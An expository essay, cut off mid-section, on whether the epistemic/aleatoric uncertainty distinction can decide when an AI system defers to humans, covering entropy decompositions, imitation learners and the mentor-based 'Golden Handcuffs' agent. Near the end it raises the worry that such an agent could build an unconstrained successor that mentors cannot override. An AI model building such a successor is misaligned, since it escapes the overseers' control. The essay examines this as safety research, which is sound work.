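# Is the Distinction Between Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty Sound Enough to Ground AI Deference?

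## Two kinds of uncertainty and the proposal to defer on one of them

Researchers in statistics and machine learning commonly divide the uncertainty in a prediction into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. A single probability does not distinguish between them. Suppose a model assigns a 50 percent probability to a fair coin landing heads. Nobody could do better. If the same model has no Swahili in its training data, it also assigns 50 percent when it has to predict whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail, although any Swahili speaker knows it means head. Both questions come from *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a survey of how the field handles the distinction.

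People who design AI systems for safety care about the difference because human attention is scarce. A system that passes every 50 percent case to a person will send them many coin flips, which they can't predict any better, while one that never passes anything on will guess at questions about Swahili that a person could answer. Some safety proposals therefore have the AI hand over the decision or look for more information when its uncertainty is epistemic, and carry on when it is aleatoric. That rule depends on the distinction being sound, and researchers disagree about whether it is.

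Uncertainty is aleatoric when people attribute it to chance or noise and more knowledge of some stated kind would not remove it. The kind of knowledge must be stated because perfect measurements of the thumb, the air and the table might make even a coin toss predictable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make an explicit exception for Laplace's demon, the imaginary being that knows the state of every particle. Uncertainty is epistemic when people attribute it to the learner's lack of knowledge, which more data or information could remove. Total uncertainty is the uncertainty from all sources combined.

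### Where the distinction came from

The split is about as old as probability theory. The philosopher Ian Hacking traced it in *The Emergence of Probability*, first published in 1975. In *Duality*, a chapter of the book's later edition, Hacking (2006) puts the birth of probability in the decade around 1660. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt published statistical inferences from records of deaths. In the same period Leibniz, then a law student, thought of applying numerical probabilities to legal problems. The word "probability" came to cover both Graunt's subject, how often things happen, and Leibniz's, how strongly to believe something on the evidence.

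In *The History of Emergences*, an essay on Hacking's book, Daston (2007) gives the two meanings of probability their usual labels, "aleatory" for frequencies and "epistemic" for degrees of belief. She illustrates the confusion between them with a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain. The forecasters may mean that they are 70 percent sure of rain, or that it rained on 70 percent of similar days in the past, which is closer to the official reading. The standard axioms of probability, from 1933, fit either meaning, so people can do the mathematics without choosing between them.

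Engineers adopted the terms to analyse risks where a bad estimate could be disastrous. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) told earthquake risk analysts to treat the two kinds separately throughout. They defined epistemic uncertainty as coming from incomplete knowledge of a phenomenon, and aleatory uncertainty as inherent in a random phenomenon. The National Research Council objected in its *Review of Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997) that the label depends on which earthquake model the analyst picks. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen built that dependence into the definition in *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), where uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it.

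Regulators and reliability engineers still use the two terms despite these doubts. The US nuclear regulator's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) classifies the random events in a risk model as aleatory and uncertainty about the model itself as epistemic. It divides epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about the model's parameters, its form and its completeness. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds as often present together and interacting.

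Machine learning researchers adopted the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" late. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025), a few were using them by 2012 and 2014, but the terms became popular only after the work of Yarin Gal and his co-authors in 2016 and 2017. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Gal (2016) complained that users of deep networks often could not tell whether a model was making a sensible prediction or "just guessing at random". The thesis's section on AI safety gives the examples of a physician diagnosing a patient, autonomous vehicles, and critical systems such as high-frequency trading.

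The safety motive is even clearer in Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), which opens with the first death involving an assisted-driving system, in May 2016. The car's perception system had confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. Kendall and Gal argued that the system might have made a better decision if it had assigned high uncertainty to that judgement.

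They then trained a network to label every pixel of a street scene and mapped both kinds of uncertainty over the image. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and for things far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty was high where the scene was visually difficult. In one failure, the network missed a footpath, and epistemic uncertainty was elevated there but aleatoric uncertainty was not. Kendall and Gal also held that epistemic uncertainty, unlike aleatoric uncertainty alone, can identify inputs that differ from the training data. If they are right, epistemic uncertainty is the natural choice for triggering an alarm.

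### Putting numbers on the two kinds

The usual measure starts from entropy, which expresses in bits how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes $y$ with probabilities $p(y)$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, since its outcome is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has none.

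A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each of several candidate models. Suppose the learner draws a coin at random from a drawer holding equal numbers of two kinds, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent of the time. Before any toss, each candidate has a probability of one half. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance it assigned to that result (0.9 for one, 0.1 for the other) and rescales, which raises the heads-heavy candidate to 90 percent. A second head raises it to almost 99 percent. These updated probabilities are the posterior, and the more the posterior concentrates on one candidate, the less the learner has left to find out about the coin.

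The posterior here is also a second-order distribution, meaning a probability distribution over probability distributions, because each candidate coin is itself a distribution over heads and tails. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that without a second-order distribution, a prediction can't represent the learner's ignorance about the coin. If one coin is certainly fair and another could have any bias from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, a standard Bayesian prediction averages over the candidates and gives a probability of one half for both coins. The statistician Ronald Fisher, whom they quote, called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge".

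Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large neural network, so practitioners approximate it. Kendall and Gal used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same input through the network many times with random parts switched off and treats the varied results as draws from the posterior. A cruder method is to train several models separately on the same task, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. A single ordinary network outputs only one set of probabilities, with no indication of how far to trust them.

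Let an ensemble have $M$ members, let member $i$ predict the distribution $p_i$, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average of the members' predictions. The entropy decomposition is then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions. The reasoning is that fixing a single model removes any doubt about which model is right, so the uncertainty left in its prediction must be due to chance. The epistemic part $I$ is the total minus the aleatoric part. It equals the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, which is how much, on average, seeing the true outcome would reveal about which model is correct.

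Bickford Smith and colleagues credit Gal and co-authors with attaching the two labels to this formula in 2017. The quantity $I$ goes back to Dennis Lindley's 1956 work on the design of experiments, and later researchers used it to choose which training examples to collect next. Bickford Smith and colleagues also argue that $I$ can be a poor estimate of what people take it to measure.

Four small ensembles show the arithmetic. Each has four members, and each member gives a probability for "heads".

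| Members' probabilities | Averaged prediction | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four ensembles predict 50 percent, and all four have a total uncertainty of 1 bit. When every member predicts 0.5, the formula counts the whole bit as aleatoric. When two members predict 0.9 and two predict 0.1, each is fairly confident but they disagree, so 0.531 bits count as epistemic. The drawer of coins gives the same figure. Before the toss, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which kind of coin it is. Whichever way the coin lands, the posterior is then 90 to 10, which leaves 0.469 bits, so the learner gains 0.531 bits from one toss.

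When the prediction is a quantity, such as the distance to a car, Kendall and Gal split its variance in a similar way. Each run of their network outputs an estimate and a noise variance. The average noise variance is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the estimates across runs is the epistemic part.

A trigger is the rule, usually a threshold, that turns such a score into a request for human attention. A threshold of 0.9 bits on total uncertainty would trigger a request for all four ensembles in the table, while a threshold of 0.3 bits on epistemic uncertainty would do so only for the last two.

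### What a system can do about its uncertainty

"Asking for help" can refer to three different actions. Deference means handing the decision, or control more broadly, to a person or a trusted policy. Information gathering means asking, retrieving or testing to decide better, while keeping control of the decision. Abstention means declining to answer or act, without handing the decision to anyone. Faced with "kichwa", a system can defer by passing the question to a Swahili speaker whose answer stands, gather information by looking the word up before answering, or abstain by leaving the answer blank. Asking a human a question can be deference or information gathering, depending on who decides after the reply, and the difference matters a great deal for oversight.

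Machine learning researchers have long studied two of these. Work on classifiers with a "reject option", which may refuse to label a difficult case, goes back to 1970. In active learning, the system picks the examples whose labels would teach it most. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that most reject-option methods rely on predicted class probabilities and so respond mainly to aleatoric uncertainty, while others refuse inputs that look unfamiliar and so respond to epistemic uncertainty. They also describe classifiers that return a set of labels. These classifiers return one label when both kinds of uncertainty are low, several when the classes overlap, and none when there is too little support for any prediction.

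Abstention can make sense under either kind of uncertainty. A medical system might reasonably decline to choose a treatment when the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss, even if it knows the odds well. If the aim is a better answer, deferring or gathering information makes sense only when some person or source has knowledge that the system lacks.

When neither is possible, the distinction matters much less. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of a system's uncertainty might be irrelevant if the system must answer at once with what it has. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the earthquake review's chapter on the subject, makes the same point with a coin flip. The uncertainty is all aleatoric before the flip and all epistemic afterward, while the result is still hidden, but a rational person would bet the same way in both cases.

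Whether a coin has already been flipped makes no difference to someone who must bet without seeing it. If the bettor can pay a small fee to look, the fee is worth paying only after the flip. An AI system that can consult a person is in the same position as the bettor who can pay to look, which is why the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty appeals to safety designers.

The proposal is that an AI should ask a human when its epistemic uncertainty is high. This works only if the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is well defined, so that there is a fact, or at least an agreed convention, about which kind a given case of uncertainty is.

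The proposal also needs a way to measure epistemic uncertainty in real systems, and the opening example shows how that measurement could fail. Four models that have never seen a word of Swahili might each answer 0.5 to the question about "kichwa". The formula would then return 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and 0 bits of epistemic uncertainty, as it does for the fair coin, and the system would not defer.

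Finally, the measure has to lead to the right action. Even if the four models split 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and trigger deferral, calling a person wastes time if that person doesn't know Swahili either, and a dictionary might have been the better choice.

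## The case for deferring when epistemic uncertainty is high

The practical argument for the proposal is that the kind of uncertainty determines what would help. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) describes two pictures that an image classifier can't label. One clearly shows an object of a kind that wasn't in the classifier's training data. A person or a better model may well recognise it, so the system should ask for help. In the other picture, something completely blocks the object from view. A person couldn't label it either, so the sensible response is to take a new picture.

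Uncertainty about the unfamiliar object is epistemic, and uncertainty about the hidden one is aleatoric. A system that knows only its total uncertainty can't tell whether to call someone or move the camera. (The labels take the picture as given. A second photograph would remove the uncertainty about the hidden object, so it is aleatoric only for a system that has to judge from the first.)

De Jong and colleagues cite work on sleep medicine for the rule of deferring when epistemic uncertainty is high. In this field, specialists or software label a night's recording with stages of sleep. Human scorers agree only 82.6 percent of the time on average, according to *Certainty about uncertainty in sleep staging* (van Gorp, Huijben and colleagues, 2022). If a model is unsure about a stretch of sleep that also divides the experts, another expert opinion won't settle much. But an expert who has seen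 many patients like this one can help when the model is unsure because it has seen few.

Deferring to an expert only helps if the expert knows the answer, though. *Automated remote sleep monitoring needs uncertainty quantification* describes a system that flagged its uncertain predictions on recordings from a device worn by elderly people. Uncertainty handling raised the model's accuracy from 63.9 to 71.2 percent, but manual review by sleep specialists was ineffective. The specialists had no specific training in reading data from such a device, and the model did better than the human expert.

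Deferring only when epistemic uncertainty is high should also take less of people's time. Each answer a person gives reduces the system's epistemic uncertainty, so it should need to defer less and less. A system that defers whenever its total uncertainty is high will keep deferring on random outcomes such as coin flips, because answers don't make them more predictable. Several theorists have proved results of this kind.

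### Agents that can't afford a mistake

How much uncertainty a system should tolerate depends on whether it can undo its mistakes. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that operate computers and robots, makes this point about the choice between acting, observing more and asking for help. A slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if the agent can reverse it, but the same uncertainty may be unacceptable if the action is irreversible.

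Standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, handles irreversible actions poorly. To be sure of eventually finding the best strategy in an arbitrary environment, an agent has to try every finite sequence of actions, including those it can't recover from. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, start from this problem and conclude that no agent can guarantee its own safety in a fully general environment, so it needs outside guidance.

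*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies whether an agent with no mentor can do well by abstaining when unsure. The agent can always abstain for a safe reward of 0, or act for a reward of at most 1 and a possible loss of any size. Caution works in some settings, but when every input is far from anything it has seen, the agent has no safe way to discover where acting would be rewarded, so it can't learn to do well.

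An AI can avoid catastrophe while learning by asking for help from a mentor, meaning a trusted person or policy that can take over. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives an algorithm whose shortfall in performance and rate of questions to the mentor both approach zero over time. The result depends on conditions, chiefly that the set of policies the mentor might be following is simple enough to learn. Without them, every algorithm either needs excessive supervision or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided it.

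### Imitating a person, and asking when the models disagree

The formal agent closest to the proposal is the learner in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which imitates a human demonstrator and defers to them when it is uncertain what they would do. It keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and shortlists the plausible ones. It takes each available action with a probability equal to the lowest that any shortlisted model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner lets the demonstrator choose.

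The four small ensembles from the previous section illustrate this rule if each member is a shortlisted model of a demonstrator who chooses between heads and tails. If all four members give heads a probability of 0.5, the minimums for heads and tails are both 0.5. These sum to 1, so the learner flips its own coin and never queries the demonstrator. If the members' probabilities are 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, the learner queries with probability 0.2. With 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, it queries with probability 0.8, and with 1, 1, 0 and 0, it always queries. The learner queries only when its models differ, so the demonstrator's randomness alone never causes a query.

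The toy example in their paper is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Her choices are partly random because clients like variety, and a client who notices that the recommendations no longer follow the preferred mix quits. The learner started with about half a million candidate models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked her an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation in three of every eight steps, so she handled roughly 4 percent of the requests.

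Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions become rarer and that the learner's behaviour converges on the demonstrator's. They also prove that if a disaster would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it stays unlikely with the learner in charge, as long as the true model remains on the shortlist. The proofs show much less than the toy run does about how quickly the questions become rarer. They limit the sum of the cubed query probabilities over the learner's whole life. With the settings of the travel example, and all models equally likely at the start, that limit is more than $10^{50}$. The sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length anyway, so the theorem shows that asking fades but gives no useful estimate of when.

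### Pessimism about events that have never happened

An agent that imitates a person is unlikely to outperform them. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) instead designed an agent that pursues rewards and could surpass its mentor, but stays cautious about anything new. The agent keeps a posterior over models of the world. If it is "95 percent pessimistic", it considers the most probable models that together make up 95 percent of the posterior, and follows the plan with the best worst-case result across them.

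To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds the worst-case estimate of its own performance by a random margin, or if that worst-case estimate is zero. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

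The safety proof relies on an idea that Ebtekar and Cohen use again. For any event $E$ that hasn't happened yet, such as the agent switching off a camera, we can imagine a copy of the true world that is identical until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until $E$ happens, the copy predicts everything as well as the truth does, so no evidence counts against it. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always has this copy among its models, so it won't bring about $E$ for the first time on its own, even if the designers never thought of $E$.

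If $\beta$ is the share of belief the agent covers, $w(\mu)$ the starting weight on the true world $\mu$, and $c_E$ the weight of the doomed copy relative to the truth, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ first is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

This can require a great deal of pessimism. If the true world has a prior probability of 1 percent and the doomed copy has a thousandth of that, a 99 percent guarantee requires $\beta = 0.9999999$.

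*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to screening individual actions. It compares the candidate theories of the world to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote might overrule that member, so the safe course is to listen to whoever predicts the most harm, adjusting for how plausible that member's theory is. The system rejects the action without handing control to anyone, which is a form of abstention.

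### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen get similar caution from a simpler design. At each step $t$ the agent sees the history so far, $h_{<t}$, takes an action, and receives an observation and a reward. The true environment, again written $\mu$, pays rewards between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't know $\mu$, so it predicts with a weighted mixture of environment models,

$$\xi=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu,$$

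and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. For the safety results, the mixture contains roughly every environment that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. An agent that maximises expected reward under this mixture is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000.

Ebtekar and Cohen add an imaginary punishment. The agent's models allow rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designer picks, although the real environment never gives a reward below 0. An agent that has collected good rewards for a long time comes to expect more of them. Trying something new could then improve its position only slightly, while some models that it hasn't been able to rule out predict a huge loss. The name refers to employees who are paid too well to risk changing jobs.

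The agent measures its prospects by its value, the discounted average of future rewards,

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t})=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_t+\gamma\,r_{t+1}+\gamma^2\,r_{t+2}+\cdots\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the futures that $\xi$ predicts if the agent follows plan $\pi$, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A future that pays 1 forever has a value of 1, and one that pays $-L$ forever has a value of $-L$. Write $V_\xi^*$ for the value of the best available plan. If $V_\xi^*\le -1$, a mentor acts for that step.

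Suppose $L$ is 99 and the agent gives probability $P$ to permanent disaster. If every other future is worth 1, its value is

$$1\cdot(1-P)-99P=1-100P.$$

If the agent assigns disaster a 1 percent probability, the value is 0 and the agent carries on. At 2 percent, the value is $-1$ and the mentor takes over. In general, the mentor takes over when the probability reaches $2/(L+1)$, which is 20 percent for $L=9$ and 0.2 percent for $L=999$. These are probabilities of disaster under the best plan the agent can find, so if one option looks dangerous and another looks fine, the agent takes the fine one without calling the mentor.

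Mentors also take over at random. At step $t$, if no mentor is already in charge, the agent starts a spell of mentor control with probability $t^{-1/3}$, which is 10 percent at step 1,000 and 1 percent at step one million. The agent learns from these spells about good strategies that it would have been too cautious to try. Each spell lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, which is about 230 at step one million if $\gamma=0.99$. Mentors would then be in charge about 70 percent of the time. Their share falls to about 4 percent by step $10^{12}$ and eventually goes to zero.

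### What the theorems guarantee

The capability theorem says that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, or better. Let $V_\mu^\tau$ be the true value of handing over to mentor $\tau$ from here on, and $V_\mu^{\mathrm{GH}}$ the true value of the agent's own policy. Then over the first $T$ steps

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\!\Big(0,\;\max_\tau V_\mu^\tau(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\mathrm{GH}}(h_{<t})\Big)^{2}\right]\le O\!\left(T^{2/3}\ln T\right),$$

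where $\tau$ ranges over the mentors that the agent picks with at least some fixed probability. The total squared shortfall grows more slowly than $T$, so the average goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter had only shown that their agent catches up with one mentor in the end, with no rate.

The constants in this rate are large. With $L=99$, $\gamma=0.99$, a single mentor, and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, $w_\mu=2^{-100}$. Each shortfall is at most 1, so the sum can't exceed $T$, and the full bound is informative only once it falls below $T$, after about $2\times10^{19}$ steps. An actual agent might learn far sooner, as the restaurant imitator did, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

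A separate result limits how often the safety rule calls a mentor. Over the agent's whole life the expected number of steps with $V_\xi^*\le-1$ is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

With the same numbers, that is about 686,000 steps. That is a lot of calls, but a finite number, whereas an alarm that responded to noise could go off forever.

The safety theorem needs a measure of novelty. Feed the history to a universal computer running a random program, and let $M_{\mathrm{stop}}(h_{<t})$ be the probability that the program halts at exactly this point. It is high when a short rule, such as "stop the first time the agent switches off a camera", picks out the present moment. The theorem says that for some constant $C$,

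$$M_{\mathrm{stop}}(h_{<t})\ge\frac{C}{L+1}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V_\xi^*(h_{<t})\le-1,$$

so a mentor acts whenever the moment is novel enough. When the agent does act for itself, the action it takes always keeps the novelty below $C/(L+1)$.

For every program that halts at this moment, the proof uses an environment in the mixture that behaves normally until the program halts and gives a reward of $-L$ from then on. All these environments fit the past perfectly, and together they hold a share of the agent's belief at least proportional to $M_{\mathrm{stop}}$. Substituting that share for $P$ in the value formula, $1-(L+1)P$, gives the theorem.

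For a particular kind of event $E$, let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises it. If

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C'}$$

for another constant $C'$, the agent never causes $E$ until a mentor has done so. After that the protection wears off. The agent may be the one to bring about the $n$-th occurrence once $n\log^2(n+1)$ exceeds $L\cdot2^{-K(E)-C'}$, so it can take up a practice that its mentors have followed often enough.

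Each extra bit in the description of a disaster doubles the $L$ that the designer needs, so the limit on safety calls rises quickly. If recognising the disaster takes 20 bits, $L$ has to be at least a million, even with the constant left out. The agent would then call a mentor over a two-in-a-million chance of permanent disaster, and the limit on safety calls would rise from 686,000 steps to about 7 billion. Any disaster that people worry about in practice surely takes more than 20 bits to recognise.

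### An agent that never computes the split

The Golden Handcuffs agent uses a single expected value and a threshold, with no ensemble or entropy decomposition to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Even so, chance alone can never trigger its safety rule. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a gamble whose odds the agent knows can't have a value below 0. Only the weight the agent gives to models that predict $-L$ can bring the value down to $-1$. Every such model is false, and the agent gives it weight only because it hasn't been able to rule it out, so the weight on $-L$ is, by construction, entirely due to ignorance.

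Ebtekar and Cohen's rule is probably the best reply to someone who doubts that anyone can measure epistemic uncertainty. The designers know that the real environment never gives a negative reward, but the agent doesn't, so they can use its caution about negative rewards as a gauge of its ignorance. Ebtekar and Cohen call what the agent responds to both epistemic uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks with measurable odds from uncertainty without them. The rule takes no account of what the mentor knows, unlike the off-switch game, a model in which a robot lets a person switch it off because that person may know better.

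But the Golden Handcuffs agent responds to a narrower kind of ignorance than the proposal was meant to address. It asks for help when it can't rule out disaster, and relies on the random periods of mentoring to fill ordinary gaps in its knowledge. Suppose its models split evenly over whether "kichwa" means head or tail, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. Guessing has an expected value of 0.5, so the agent guesses, whereas the imitation learner would have asked.

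### How far the assumptions hold

The capability theorem and the limit on safety calls assume that the mixture includes the true environment. Both contain $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, which becomes infinite if the true environment has no weight. The assumption is mild for a mixture of all computable environments, and Cohen and Hutter call it innocuous, but it is not mild for anything engineers could build. Cohen and colleagues admit that in many contexts nobody can meet the matching assumption about the demonstrator, since a computational model will never quite match a real person. Bengio and colleagues also need the true theory to start with some weight. The Golden Handcuffs safety theorem doesn't need this assumption, because its proof uses only the doomed worlds and does not involve $w_\mu$.

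It does need the prior to include those doomed worlds, and no computer can calculate that prior. Cohen and Hutter showed how to restrict the models to ones that run within a time limit, but Ebtekar and Cohen say the resulting algorithm is still very slow. They hope that neural networks already approximate this kind of prior well enough for engineers to adapt existing methods. They report no experiments, and say that only experiments can show whether any setting of $L$ is both safe enough and useful enough for real tasks.

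The choice of prior matters even in theory. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter built a "dogmatic prior", which gives a high probability to a world that punishes any departure from a chosen policy with zero reward forever. AIXI with this prior follows the policy, however foolish, and never learns that the punishment isn't real. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the result as a reason why AIXI may never come to act optimally, and notes that better exploration can fix this. Golden Handcuffs puts the same technique to good use, with mentors doing the exploring. But the agent's caution then depends heavily on how its designers set the prior and $L$. Ordinary observations can't refute the hypothesis that some event will bring disaster until that event happens, and the design leaves it to the mentors to cause it.

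So the mentors have to be safe. This is often less demanding than human oversight, because a mentor needs to know only one safe action, not recognise every dangerous one. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to spot a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never have taken those actions themselves. But a mentor can still take over in a bad position. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the results of what the other policies have done, and a careful driver who takes the wheel mid-skid may still crash.

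The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. A large $L$ rules out disasters along with any achievement that a short program could recognise but none of the mentors could reach. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, provided someone can verify that they are safe.

Their last worry is that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and that a mentor may be unable to stop the successor by overriding the original agent. If a short program could recognise when an agent is building a successor, the safety theorem would already prevent the agent from being the first to build one. The danger is a successor that looks like ordinary software, particularly if the mentors write software too.

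## The view that the split depends on the modeller

The proposal to defer on epistemic uncertainty treats the kind of uncertainty as something a system can discover. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, writing about structural safety, thought that the modeller decides it. In their view, an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if not. A modeller who calls an uncertainty aleatory is therefore telling colleagues that nobody on the project expects to reduce it. Chabridon (2020), in a lecture for engineers, summed up the view by saying that the label depends more on the analyst's choice than on nature.

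Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still thought the choice mattered, and not only for planning. Epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on each other, and a modeller who labels it aleatoric may miss this. A system that guesses the results of 100 coin flips will get about 50 right. Suppose it instead translates a text in which "kichwa" appears 100 times, and uses one translation throughout that has a 50 percent chance of being right. It will get all 100 right or all 100 wrong. The chance of error on any one item is the same in both cases, but the translation errors all occur together.

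### What the learner can observe

The earlier drawer of coins, half of which land heads 90 percent of the time and half 10 percent, shows how the same uncertainty can change from epistemic to aleatoric. A learner that keeps tossing one coin soon works out which kind it has, so its uncertainty about the kind is epistemic. If it instead puts the coin back and draws again at random before every toss, it can only predict heads with a probability of one half, however many tosses it sees. Its uncertainty about the kind of coin is now aleatoric. If someone prints the kind on each coin, the learner can remove that uncertainty again.

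Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, give the general formula. Let $Y$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, let $x$ be what the learner observes, and let $Z$ be something it doesn't observe, here the kind of coin. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)}_{0.25}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x,Z)\big]}_{0.09}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,Z]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]\big)^2\Big]}_{0.16}.$$

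A learner that can't see the markings will count the whole 0.25 as aleatoric, while one that can see them will count only 0.09.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the same thing in classification. Two classes may overlap when the learner uses one feature and separate cleanly when it also uses a second. Adding the second feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty, but it raises epistemic uncertainty because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

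A missing feature can also hide the cases that most need attention. Suppose nine coins in ten land heads 99 percent of the time and the tenth is fair. A learner that can't tell them apart will assign every toss a variance of about 0.056, although a fair coin's variance is 0.25. An alarm set to go off at a variance of 0.1 would therefore miss every fair coin. Gruber and colleagues point out that a model with a missing variable can underestimate the noise for some inputs in this way.

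### Which models the learner can consider

Computers usually produce random-looking numbers with a pseudo-random generator, a fixed rule that turns a short starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence. A toy generator might start at 7 and repeatedly multiply by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. This gives 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on, covering every number from 0 to 15 before it repeats.

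A learner that only tracks how often each of the 16 numbers in the sequence comes up will end up giving each a probability of one sixteenth. This leaves 4 bits of uncertainty about the next number, which more data won't reduce. Another learner might also consider every rule that multiplies the previous number by a constant, adds another constant and takes the remainder after division by 16. It needs only the first three numbers to find the right rule, and then it has no uncertainty left. Whether more data can remove the uncertainty therefore depends on which rules the learner considers.

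Good generators are much harder to solve. In cryptography, a generator stretches a random seed of $k$ bits into a longer string of $n$ bits that no reasonably fast program can tell apart from true randomness. Such generators are only conjectured to exist, though modern cryptography relies on them. If the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million, the entropy of the output is at most 128 bits, because the seed determines the whole string. A learner with unlimited time could try every seed until one fitted. But Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that for learners limited to fast programs, almost all of the $n$ bits are unpredictable and the string contains almost nothing to learn.

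Even textbook examples of chance can be classified either way. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the unpredictability that remains when the agent knows its environment, and gives the shape of the next piece in Tetris as an example. But computer games normally make such choices with a pseudo-random generator, so whether uncertainty about the next piece is aleatoric depends on whether "knowing the environment" includes knowing the generator's state.

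### Model bias

Model bias is the error that remains because the available models are too simple. Suppose the truth is $y=x^2$ with no noise, $x$ is spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, and the learner can only fit straight lines. The best line is $y=1/3$, and its mean squared error is $4/45$, or about 0.089.

If someone trains an ensemble of such models on plenty of data, and each model estimates a single noise level, every member will learn this line and a noise variance of 0.089. Because the members agree, the standard formula counts all of that variance as aleatoric, although nothing in the data is random.

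Researchers disagree about whether it is a mistake to call model bias aleatoric. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes two camps. One counts as aleatoric any error that the best model in the chosen class would still make with unlimited data. This includes model bias, since a linear model can't fit a curve however much data it gets. This camp can also appeal to a principle, which some theorists treat as an axiom, that all epistemic uncertainty should disappear as the data grow without limit.

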